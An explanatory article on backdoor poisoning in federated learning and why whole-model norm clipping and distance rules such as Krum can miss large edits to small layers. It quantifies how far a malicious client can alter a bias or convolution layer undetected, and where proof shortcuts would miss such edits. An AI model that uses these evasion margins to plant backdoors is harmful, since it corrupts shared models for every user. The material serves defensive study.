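# Layer-wise anomaly detection in federated learning: why whole-model norm checks can miss concentrated edits to small layers

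## Federated learning and what the server can measure

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were collected, such as on phones, in hospitals or on factory sensors. The participants, called clients, train copies of the model locally and send only their changes to a central server, which merges them. Some clients may be faulty or hostile, so the server has reason to check each change before merging it. The simplest check is on the change's overall size. Layer-wise anomaly detection applies such checks to each layer of the model separately, because a large change to a small layer can have little effect on the overall size.

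### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers w. Each client i runs a few passes of ordinary gradient descent over its own examples and ends up with a slightly different list, w_i. The difference is the client update:

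u_i = w_i − w

The server then averages the updates and gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples n_i, where n is the total over the clients in the round:

w_new = w + Σ (n_i / n) u_i

(In the original algorithm, clients return the whole model w_i, and the average comes out the same.) Then the next round begins. In most of their experiments on handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues had 100 clients and drew 10 per round.

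Raw data never leave the client in federated learning, and *TechDispatch #1/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, presents this as the method's privacy advantage. The updates that clients send can still leak information about the data, and *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), warns against treating them as anonymous. One response is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server, but the checks described below need each client's individual update.

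### Poisoned updates and honest disagreement

The privacy benefit comes with a security risk. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that the server controls neither the data a client trains on nor the update it sends. A plain average offers little protection. They restate the known result that a single client that knows the other updates can push the weighted average to any value.

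NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. It distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade the model on everything, from targeted and backdoor attacks, which change its behaviour on a small set of inputs. In federated learning, the attacker sends the server a poisoned update. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, give the example of a white patch in the corner of an image that makes a classifier return the attacker's label. On clean images the model works as before, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. The attack is also harder for the server to detect, since an update that has to preserve normal accuracy will look much like an honest one. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning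 via Direction Alignment Inspection*, therefore argue that size alone is a poor test for backdoors.

Honest updates differ considerably from one another because clients hold different data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are random draws from one common pool. Client data are usually non-IID, since one person may photograph dogs and another receipts. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting the digit images by label, cutting them into 200 shards and giving each client two, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. An honest client with only threes and eights will train its copy of the model to favour those digits and suppress the rest. With the same local training settings, their small convolutional network needed about 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on IID data and more than 200 on this split.

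Honest clients' updates can point in very different directions. In one round that Wan and colleagues examined, with 16 honest clients and 4 attackers, one pair of honest updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 and another had −0.54 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). Similarities between attackers and honest clients were around −0.08, well within that range.

### Layers of very unequal size

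A neural network's parameters are grouped into named blocks. The digit network described by McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, and its architecture determines how many are in each block. The last column below gives each layer's share of the update's length if training moved every parameter by the same amount. Length grows with the square root of the parameter count, so the shares add up to one only after squaring.

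| Layer (weights and biases together) | Parameters | Share of parameters | Share of length if all move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 832 | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| Second convolution | 51,264 | 3.1% | 0.18 |
| Fully connected | 1,606,144 | 96.6% | 0.98 |
| Output | 5,130 | 0.3% | 0.06 |

One layer holds nearly all of the network's 1.66 million parameters. The output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice among ten digits, holds only about one in 324. Software usually stores weights and biases as separate blocks, so a defence may also treat the ten output biases as their own layer, though they contribute almost nothing to any total taken over the whole model.

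### Four signals

Write u_i,l for the part of client i's update that falls in layer l. The layer update norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖u_i,l‖

The relative norm divides this by the whole-model norm, the length of the same client's entire update:

‖u_i,l‖ / ‖u_i‖

Direction needs something to compare against. A common choice is the coordinate-wise median m_l: for each parameter in the layer, take the middle value over all clients. The cosine to the median is

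(u_i,l · m_l) / (‖u_i,l‖ ‖m_l‖)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Sign agreement ignores size altogether. It is the share of the layer's parameters that the client moves in the same direction as a reference, such as the majority direction over clients:

(number of parameters with matching sign) / (number of parameters in the layer)

In this example, five clients train a model that includes a layer with three parameters, and the fifth client is malicious. Every client's changes to the rest of the model have length 24. The coordinate-wise median of the clients' changes to the layer is (1, 2, 2), and the majority direction is upward for all three parameters.

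| Client | Update in the layer | Layer update norm | Relative norm | Cosine to the median | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 2) | 3.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 3/3 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 2) | 3.00 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 3/3 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2) | 3.74 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 3/3 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 4.12 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 3/3 |
| 5 | (−6, 2, 3) | 7.00 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 2/3 |

Client 5's whole-model norm is 25.0 and client 1's is 24.2, a difference of about 3%. Inside the layer, however, client 5's update is more than twice as long as client 1's and points in a different direction.

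In other cases the signals disagree. An update of (10, 20, 20) has a perfect cosine and perfect sign agreement, and only its norm is unusual. With (−0.1, 2, 2), sign agreement drops to 2/3, as it does for client 5, but the cosine stays at 0.93 because the reversed parameter barely moved. Xu and colleagues address this weakness of sign counting by checking only the parameters an update changes most. If only the largest entry is counted, client 5's agreement falls from 2/3 to zero. They also compute the cosine against the current global model instead of the median. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same sign formula.

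This literature uses "relative" in several senses. *TinyGuard* (2026) uses the one just defined, dividing a layer's norm by the norm of the same client's whole update. The word can also mean relative to other clients. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, divides the client's value for each weight matrix by the median value of a reference group and flags ratios that are too high or too low. In a third sense, the baseline is the layer's existing weights, so the ratio measures how large the client's proposed change is compared with the layer itself. From here on, relative norm has the first sense unless the text names another baseline.

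### From a signal to an anomaly score

A relative norm of 0.28 would be very large for the output layer of the digit network and very small for the fully connected one, so the server compares each client's relative norm with those of the other clients for the same layer. It usually subtracts the median over clients, divides by a measure of spread, and compares the result with a threshold.

Many defences measure spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the clients' absolute distances from the median. In the example, the layer update norms have a median of 3.74 and a MAD of 0.74, so client 5 scores (7.00 − 3.74) / 0.74, or about 4.4. The attacker's own value would inflate both the mean and the standard deviation if those were used instead. With five clients, no value, however extreme, can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean.

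Small differences in the scoring formula can noticeably change a client's score. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, a conventional factor that makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data, and sets the threshold at 3. Client 5 then scores 2.96, just below the threshold. Xu and colleagues subtract the median but divide by the standard deviation, which gives client 5 a score of 2.2. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be applied in another without the formula it was set for.

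The MAD can also be zero when there are few clients. Four of the five sign agreements above equal 1, so their MAD is zero and the score is undefined. Al-Masri, whose score measures the squared distance between a client's whole update and the median update, never lets the divisor fall below half the median distance. A similar floor for sign agreement would give client 5 a score of −0.67, which is too close to zero to be flagged. The floor prevents absurd scores but loses some sensitivity, and it would need to be tuned again for each signal. Some defences keep more detail, such as *FedLNS* (2026), which uses a separate median and MAD for every coordinate.

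The server can respond to a high score by dropping the client from the round or reducing its weight. In Al-Masri's fixed version, a client with a score of 3 or less keeps its normal weight, and one with a score of 4 keeps about 14% of it.

The median could also replace the average, as it does in some older defences, but this reduces accuracy when clients' data are heterogeneous. In Al-Masri's image-classification tests with three attackers among ten clients, the coordinate-wise median reached 71% accuracy against crude random noise, while plain averaging fell to 9%. Against a subtle attack, the median reached 49% and averaging 68%. Using the median only as a reference for comparison avoids much of that loss.

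A high score shows that an update is unusual, but *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) has an explicit rule that this is not conclusive proof of malice. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) uses a median-and-MAD score to look for a client whose images are merely noisy, rotated or blurred. Layer-wise scores are especially prone to flagging honest clients. According to *PoCQ*, an honest client with an unusual mix of labels may typically deviate in just one weight matrix, so the defence rejects an update only when several matrices are flagged. That seems a sensible way to spare honest clients, but it would also spare an attacker who confines the damage to one matrix.

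### The honest majority

All of this assumes that more than half of the clients are honest. If so, the median of each parameter lies within the range of honest values. Once attackers are the majority, they can set the median to whatever value they like, and the honest clients become the outliers. Wan and colleagues describe the assumption as typical of existing work and design their defence to work without it.

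Honest clients have to be the majority in each round, not just in the whole pool. Al-Masri ran one test with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and drew 20 per round. An average round includes six attackers, but the number varies, and random sampling should give a group that is at least half attackers in about one round in seventy.

Even a large honest majority gives weaker protection when honest clients disagree. If eight honest clients split five to three over whether a parameter should rise, two attackers can force a tie by siding with the three. Al-Masri leaves coordinated attacks that shift the median to future work.

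### Measuring whether a defence works

Four measures recur in the experiments. Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the final model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it classifies as the attacker wants. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags.

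Wan and colleagues measure attack success rate on a test set that includes images already in the attacker's target class, so even a clean model scores about one divided by the number of classes. On a ten-class dataset, a result near 10% means the attack failed.

Detection rates, attack success and main-task accuracy need to be read together. Wan and colleagues tested FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction and removes the outliers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Against an early backdoor attack, FLAME flagged every attacker and held attack success to 9%, but it excluded 31% of the honest clients. Against 3DFed, a newer attack designed for stealth, and with strongly non-IID data, it flagged none of the attackers and 56% of the honest clients. Attack success reached 97%, yet main-task accuracy was 80%, only about three points below plain averaging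 under the same attack.

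## A single norm for the whole model

A server can limit the damage any client does without working out which clients are malicious. It sets a maximum length C, the clipping bound, and shortens every update that exceeds it:

u_i → u_i · min(1, C / ‖u_i‖)

With a bound of 2, an update of length 8 shrinks to a quarter of its length, and one of length 1.5 stays unchanged. To do this, the server needs only one number per client, the whole-model norm.

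### Clipping as a backdoor defence

Clipping came to federated learning from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for hiding any one participant's contribution. To apply it, the server clips each update and then adds random noise to the average. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues tested this against their own attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked when 50 were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

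Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied clipping as a defence in its own right and got a better result. They trained a small convolutional network on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One client in every round was malicious and tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. It scaled up its update so that averaging would not dilute it, which also increased the update's norm. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. The attack still worked when the bound was 5, although adding a little noise helped.

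With 30 clients of equal weight and a bound of 3, no single client can move the global model by more than 3/30, or 0.1, in a round. Sun and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the bound. Such an attacker will stay just inside it, so it makes no difference whether the server shortens or discards longer updates.

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) observed on three datasets that honest updates get shorter as training proceeds. A fixed bound that is tight at the start therefore gives attackers room to scale up their updates later. FLAME instead sets a new bound each round, equal to the median of the clients' whole-model norms. It drops outliers in a grouping step, clips the remaining updates to the median, averages them and adds noise in proportion to the bound. The median includes the dropped updates so that it stays within the honest range even if the grouping removed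 honest clients by mistake.

FLAME also gives every client equal weight in the average, rather than weighting by the number of training examples, because a malicious client can misreport that number. An inflated count would give the client's update more weight and undo part of the benefit of clipping its length.

Setting the bound at the median shortens about half of all updates, most of them honest. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) expected this to slow training drastically, so *RoFL* uses 1.5 times the median instead. *SLVR* (2025) still uses a rule of this kind, with an adjustable multiple of the median, and separately tests each client's accuracy on validation data.

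### What a bound stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Without a bound, an attacker who controlled one client for one round could plant a backdoor by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 on the digits or 100 on CIFAR-10. Fixed norm bounds of 4 and 5 prevented this, even for three attacks designed to account for a norm bound. An attacker who took part in every round did better without a bound, keeping attack success above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10, but a bound of 1.5 times the median norm stopped this attack too.

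The bound becomes less useful as the number of malicious clients grows, because each can contribute up to the limit. In the digit experiments, attack success was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious and above 50% when 26.7% were.

Those attacks targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens. When Lycklama and colleagues switched to rare ones, such as sevens written in the European style, the bound only slowed the attack, which reached 50% success after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that few honest clients hold examples of the rare inputs, so honest training does little to correct the error. When they added an artificial pixel pattern to common inputs, the attack that had previously failed succeeded. A triggered backdoor is therefore among the harder cases for clipping, at least if the attacker can keep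 taking part. Norm bounding was also less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that it left attack success at 60% or more on three tasks built from Reddit comments.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this more generally, measuring an attack by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Defences that remove outliers or limit their influence work best when that distance is large, but any such defence that still lets the model learn will let a backdoor through at some smaller distance. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases one. They propose combining a filter such as FLAME with server-side fine-tuning on a small clean dataset, because the fine-tuning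 removes weakly planted backdoors. They report no successful attack on their best combinations.

Their distance is a length over all parameters together. By that measure, a drastic change to a small layer is a small deviation.

### One factor for every layer

Clipping multiplies every entry of an update by the same number k. The layer update norm becomes k‖u_i,l‖ and the whole-model norm becomes k‖u_i‖, so the relative norm doesn't change. The update's direction and the signs of its entries don't change either.

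Clipping the whole-model norm can have little effect, as the earlier example with five clients shows. Their whole-model norms run from 24.2 to 25.0, with a median of 24.3. If the server clips to the median, it multiplies the malicious client's update by 0.97. The update's norm in the distorted layer falls from 7.0 to 6.8, while the honest clients have norms of 3.0 to 4.1 there. The layer's norm is still 0.28 of the whole update's norm.

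How far can a layer change before the whole-model norm gives it away? Squared lengths add up over layers, so the squared norm of an update is the squared norm of one layer plus that of everything else. Let N be the whole-model norm and s the layer's share of the squared norm:

s = ‖u_i,l‖² / N²

This is the relative norm squared. The layer contributes sN² and the rest contributes (1 − s)N². Multiplying the layer's update by c multiplies its contribution by c² and leaves the rest alone, so the new squared norm is

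c²sN² + (1 − s)N² = N²(1 + s(c² − 1))

and the whole-model norm grows by the factor

√(1 + s(c² − 1))

When s is tiny, even a large c barely changes the result. The table applies the formula to the digit network of McMahan and colleagues, again assuming that training moves every parameter by the same amount. The last column gives the c at which the whole-model norm reaches 1.5 times its original value. If the client's original norm was the median, the bound used by Lycklama and colleagues would begin to shorten the update at that value of c.

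| Layer | Share s of the squared norm | Growth in whole-model norm when c = 10 | c at which the norm reaches 1.5 times the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 96.6% | 883% | 1.5 |
| Second convolution | 3.1% | 101% | 6.4 |
| Output | 0.31% | 14% | 20 |
| First convolution | 0.05% | 2.4% | 50 |
| The ten output biases alone | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 456 |

A bound on the norm of the whole update constrains the fully connected layer almost as tightly as a bound on that layer alone, but it hardly constrains the ten biases. The same dilution affects other distances computed over all parameters at once, including the one used in Krum, a rule that selects updates close to their neighbours.

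### A small layer next to a large one

The server's ability to detect the change depends on how much honest clients' updates vary, which the formula leaves out. For example, a model might have two layers, one with 1,000,000 parameters and an update norm of 10, the other with 100 parameters and an update norm of 0.1. The typical parameter moves by 0.01 in both, so the small layer's norm is lower only because it has fewer parameters. The whole-model norm is √(100 + 0.01), or 10.0005.

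Now a malicious client either multiplies the small layer's update by 10 or reverses its direction. The cosines below compare the altered update with the original.

| Update | Whole-model norm | Whole-model cosine | Small layer's norm | Small layer's cosine | Share of all signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0005 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small layer multiplied by 10 | 10.05 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
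| Small layer reversed | 10.0005 | 0.9998 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.01% |

The tenfold increase in the small layer's norm, from 0.1 to 1.0, raises the whole-model norm by about 0.05, or 0.5%. If the whole-model norms of honest clients have a standard deviation of 0.5, this is a tenth of a standard deviation, and no reasonable threshold would flag it. If honest norms in the small layer have a standard deviation of 0.01, the increase in that layer is 90 standard deviations.

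Reversing the layer's update changes neither the whole-model norm nor the layer's own norm, so a server that checked only norms would miss it. The whole-model cosine barely changes either, since it is 1 − 2s, where s is the layer's share of the squared norm, about 0.0001. Only the cosine or the signs within the layer reveal the reversal, because that cosine becomes −1 and every nonzero sign flips.

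The factor of 90 depends on honest clients agreeing closely about the small layer. If their standard deviation there is 0.1 instead of 0.01, some honest clients will hardly move the layer and others will move it two or three times as far as usual. A malicious client that doubles its update in the layer is then only one standard deviation above the typical value, well within the range of honest clients. The layer's norm is still hundreds of times more sensitive than the whole-model norm, which rises by only 0.003 standard deviations, but it is too weak a signal to act on. A tenfold increase would still stand out, at 9 standard deviations.

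Checking more layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If honest norms follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations in either direction flags about 0.3% of honest clients on a single norm. With 100 layers that vary independently, it flags nearly a quarter of them in at least one layer. Real layers don't vary independently, so the true figure would be different. Still, a server that scores every layer needs either stricter thresholds or a rule for combining the scores.

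### Small norms and large effects

This matters because a change too small to affect the whole-model norm may still affect what the model does. The norm measures how far the parameters moved, but the effect on the output depends on where in the network they are.

The output layer of the digit network adds one bias to each digit's score. Raising the bias for "1" by 2 multiplies the odds of "1" against every other digit by e², about 7.4, on every image. This change has a norm of 2. A change with the same norm spread evenly over the 1.6 million parameters of the fully connected layer would move each parameter by about 0.0016, and if the signs were random, the effects would mostly cancel.

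Attackers can also keep the norm of the entire update small. Wan and colleagues explain that some newer attacks add a penalty during training that keeps the poisoned model close to the current global one. Such an update works without scaling, and clipping doesn't change it. In the round that the team examined, the 3DFed attackers' whole-model norms could be even smaller than those of honest clients.

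### Why servers still use one norm

The main advantage of a single norm is that it is easier to maintain than per-layer norms, because operators have one threshold to tune instead of dozens and fewer false alarms to handle. Efficiency is the usual argument for it, but it saves little computation if the server can read the updates. The server already has to square every entry and add up the squares to compute the whole-model norm, so keeping a subtotal for each layer adds almost no work.

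Under secure aggregation, the server cannot read individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. Because the server sees only the sum, it cannot compute a client's norm, a median over clients, or a cosine to that median. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that clipping would need some form of cryptographic proof in this setting, and that doing this efficiently was an open problem. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even norm bounding, which it describes as one of the more straightforward checks on client updates.

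A malicious client has no reason to clip its own update, so RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, requires each client to prove that its update respects the bound. RoFL uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything more about them. For each parameter of its update, the client first sends a commitment, which hides the value and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add these commitments together without seeing the values, and the result is a commitment to their sum.

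To prove a bound on the Euclidean (L2) norm, the client sends a second set of commitments to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares are correct. The server adds up the squares without opening the commitments, and the client proves that the total is below C². The client must also prove that each parameter lies within a fixed range. Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around, like the mileage counter on an old car, so without this proof the client could choose a huge value that brings the total back to a small one.

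RoFL also supports a bound on the largest single entry, the L∞ norm, which needs only the range proofs. RoFL lets the server choose C by asking clients for their norms and taking a multiple of the median. Clients may lie, but a minority of liars can't push the median outside the range of the honest clients' norms.

The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, Lycklama and colleagues found that a powerful client took 157 seconds to produce the L2 proof and a weak one took 514 seconds. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client's proof. These times and upload sizes grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

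### Shortcuts that affect small layers

Lycklama and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the cost, and both turn out to matter for edits to a small layer.

An L∞ bound limits the largest entry in the update, so the size of the other layers doesn't affect it. In the two-layer example, the tenfold change moves a typical parameter of the small layer by 0.1 instead of 0.01, and an L∞ bound would catch that if entries in honest updates stay well below 0.1 everywhere. Checking only a random sample of the parameters, which the server picks after the clients have committed to their values, cuts the client's time from 154 seconds to 9 for the 262,000-parameter update.

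The sample is large enough to catch an attack reliably only if many parameters exceed the bound. RoFL assumes at least 0.5% of them do and accepts a one in 100 million chance of missing the attack, which requires about 3,700 checks for a large model. In the two-layer example, the small layer holds only 0.01% of the parameters. Even if all 100 of them exceeded the bound, 3,700 checks would miss every one about 69% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss an attack on very few parameters, but consider such an attack hypothetical because it would be tightly constrained. That assumption seems less safe now because small layers can have large effects, which is partly why the defences in later sections exist.

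Sampling doesn't work for the L2 bound, because a single unchecked parameter could make the total wrap around. Instead, clients compress the update by training a much shorter list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into a full update with the same L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters, this reduced the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, compared with 21 for secure aggregation without any checks. Accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. The projection mixes the layers together, so the short list doesn't have separate entries for each layer.

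### Could a proof cover each layer?

Later systems have mostly improved the protocol and kept the same two bounds. *OPA* (2024) describes proving an L2 or L∞ bound as the typical way to check a client's hidden input. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with several earlier ones. The table shows how the work grows, leaving out constant factors, where ℓ is the number of parameters, n is the number of clients and C is a smaller group of clients that helps with decryption.

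| System | Checks it supports | Work for an ordinary client | Communication rounds | Finishes despite disruptive clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any | ℓn² | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | L2, L∞ | ℓ log n | 6 | No |
| ACORN-detect | L2, L∞ | ℓ log n | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust | L2, L∞ | ℓ log n + log² n | 6 + log n | Yes |
| Armadillo | L2, L∞ | ℓ + C | 3 | Yes |

Armadillo mainly reduces the number of rounds, which matters because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one, but it takes about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the overhead of the proofs. Its lattice-based method ties L2 and L∞ bounds directly to the encrypted updates, so it doesn't need a separate range proof for every parameter.

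EIFFeL could in principle enforce a bound for each layer, since it accepts any check. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so going from 100 clients to 1,000 multiplies it by about 100.

RoFL's design seems to allow per-layer checks with less overhead. It already has a sealed square for every parameter, so the server could add these up within each layer instead of over the whole update, and the client would prove one bound per layer. Most of the overhead comes from range proofs for individual parameters, which would stay the same, so a few dozen extra proofs should add little. This is an inference from how the system works, not a measured result. Per-layer bounds would rule out the compression shortcut unless clients compressed each layer separately.

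The server would also need a median for each layer, so clients would have to report a norm for each one. Lycklama and colleagues consider it acceptable for a client to reveal one norm because this affects privacy only marginally. A norm for every layer reveals more. *PoCQ* found that an unusual mix of labels can show up in a single weight matrix, and a client might reasonably want to keep that mix private. *SLVR* avoids the problem for the whole-model norm by having several parties jointly compute the norms and their median without any of them seeing the values. This involves sorting hidden numbers, which a layer-wise version would have to repeat for each layer.

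Even with a bound on every layer, the proofs would establish only that no layer's update is too long. The reversed layer in the example has exactly the right norm, so catching it requires a proof about direction. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) does prove a cosine check, but uses one cosine for the whole model. It compares each client's update with the sum over all clients, because medians and sorting take a lot of computation to prove. Its proofs also serve a different purpose. They let clients and outside auditors confirm that the server, which receives every update unencrypted, applied its filter honestly.

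## Distance rules applied layer by layer

A norm bound checks each update on its own, whereas another family of defences compares the updates with one another and keeps those close to the rest. These defences grew out of research on distributed computing, where a participant that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction, is called Byzantine. They usually measure closeness by the Euclidean distance over all parameters, which can hide a change to a small layer just as the whole-model norm can. An obvious remedy is to apply the same rules to each layer separately.

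### Krum and GeoMed

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed the best known of these rules, Krum. Suppose n clients send updates and at most f of them are malicious. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², over the n − f − 2 updates u_j nearest to u_i

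The server uses the update with the lowest score as the global update and discards the rest. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with 100 clients Krum can tolerate up to 48 attackers if the server sets f high enough.

Krum leaves distant updates out of each score because malicious clients could otherwise use them to get a bad update selected. Suppose five honest clients send the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two malicious clients send 20 and 105. The average of all seven is 20, and the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of numbers. A rule that added up the squared distances to every other update would therefore select 20. It would not select 105, but that value raises the average to 20. With f = 2, Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours. The honest values 2, 3 and 4 tie with a score of 6, while 20 scores 770, so Krum selects an honest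 value.

GeoMed also returns a single client's update, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others. It sums distances rather than squared distances, so distant updates have less influence, and in the example it returns 4. GeoMed is a substitute for the geometric median that takes less computation. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and it may not be one of the updates itself.

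Non-IID data cause problems for both Krum and the geometric median. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), when honest updates form several groups, Krum may switch between groups or choose a malicious update placed between them. The geometric median may be a compromise that matches no client's direction.

### What a sum over many coordinates lets through

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, identified a further weakness, which comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A Euclidean distance cannot distinguish a small disagreement on every coordinate from a large one on a single coordinate. If two honest updates differ by δ in each of d parameters, the distance between them is

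√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = δ√d

If two honest updates differ by δ in each of d parameters, the Euclidean distance between them is δ√d. A third update that matches the first in all but one parameter, and differs there by δ√d, is just as far from the first. With a million parameters, that single difference can be 1,000 times the typical difference between honest updates without increasing the distance.

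Each parameter has less leeway when a change covers more parameters. If the change is spread evenly over m of the model's d parameters, each can be off by δ√(d/m), where δ is the typical disagreement per parameter. For a layer of 600 parameters in a model of 1.6 million, that is still about 52δ.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan to fix this. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the values closest to it. This second step excludes extreme values in any single parameter, so an attacker's leeway there falls to the order of δ, however many parameters the model has. But Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates at most 24 attackers among 100 clients, compared with 48 for Krum.

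### One rule per layer

Layerwise Cosine Aggregation applies a distance rule to each layer, rather than to the whole model or to single parameters. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) motivate it in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* with a small convolutional network from their own experiments. Its first convolutional layer has about 600 parameters, and its first dense (fully connected) layer has 1.6 million. When the distance covers all the parameters, the choice of client depends largely on the dense layer, so the chosen client's convolutional layer enters the global model with almost no check.

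In the layer-wise scheme, the server splits each update into layers, runs Krum or another rule on each layer as if it were a separate model, and joins the selected layers into a full update. This removes the 52-fold leeway, because the dense layer no longer contributes to the convolutional layer's distances. Leeway remains within each layer, however. A single one of the convolutional layer's 600 parameters can still be off by about 24 times the typical disagreement, and a single parameter in the dense layer by more than 1,200 times.

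García-Márquez and colleagues also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two clients' updates. They do this because the dense layer remains difficult even on its own, with about 100 updates to compare in 1.6 million dimensions. Because cosine distance ignores length, the server first clips the updates to the median norm.

They argue that this switch preserves the guarantees of a rule like Krum, because both distances rank vectors of equal length in the same order. For vectors a and b of length 1,

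‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

Clipping to the median norm shortens the longer updates but leaves the shorter ones unchanged, so Euclidean and cosine distance can still rank clients differently. Suppose the median norm is 1 and one client's update is (1, 0). A second client's update of (0.2, 0) is at cosine distance 0 from it, and a third client's update of (0.8, 0.6) is at cosine distance 0.2. In Euclidean distance, the third is closer to the first, at about 0.63 compared with 0.8 for the second. The two distances would always give the same ranking if the server rescaled every update to the same length, but that is a different algorithm.

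García-Márquez and colleagues do not specify whether the server clips each layer to its own median or the whole update to a single median. The difference matters a lot for concentrated edits, because clipping only the whole-model norm would leave the length of a small layer's update almost unchecked. They found that in EfficientNet-B0, a larger image network, long updates in the batch-normalization layers, which rescale values between the main layers, can make the model useless. They credit clipping with mitigating the problem.

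### The resilience proof

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions against any f malicious clients, even clients that know the rule and everyone else's updates. In their setting, each honest client sends a noisy estimate of the true gradient g, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. The first condition is that the rule's output F must, on average, point roughly the same way as g:

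⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

Here E F is the average output, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and α is an angle below 90 degrees. A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. The second condition restricts how much the output can fluctuate by requiring the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of its length to stay within limits set by the honest estimates. Under further assumptions about the learning rate and the error function, training then reaches a region where the gradient is small.

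For Krum, they derive

sin α = η √d σ / ‖g‖

where √d σ is the typical length of the error in an honest estimate and η depends only on n and f. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, η is about 9.5, so honest errors must stay below roughly a tenth of the gradient's length for the guarantee to hold at all.

García-Márquez and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if a rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, so is the same rule applied layer by layer. Their proof adds one layer at a time. Dot products and squared lengths over the whole model are sums over its layers, so adding up the first condition of resilience for each layer gives that condition for the whole model, with α equal to the largest angle of any layer.

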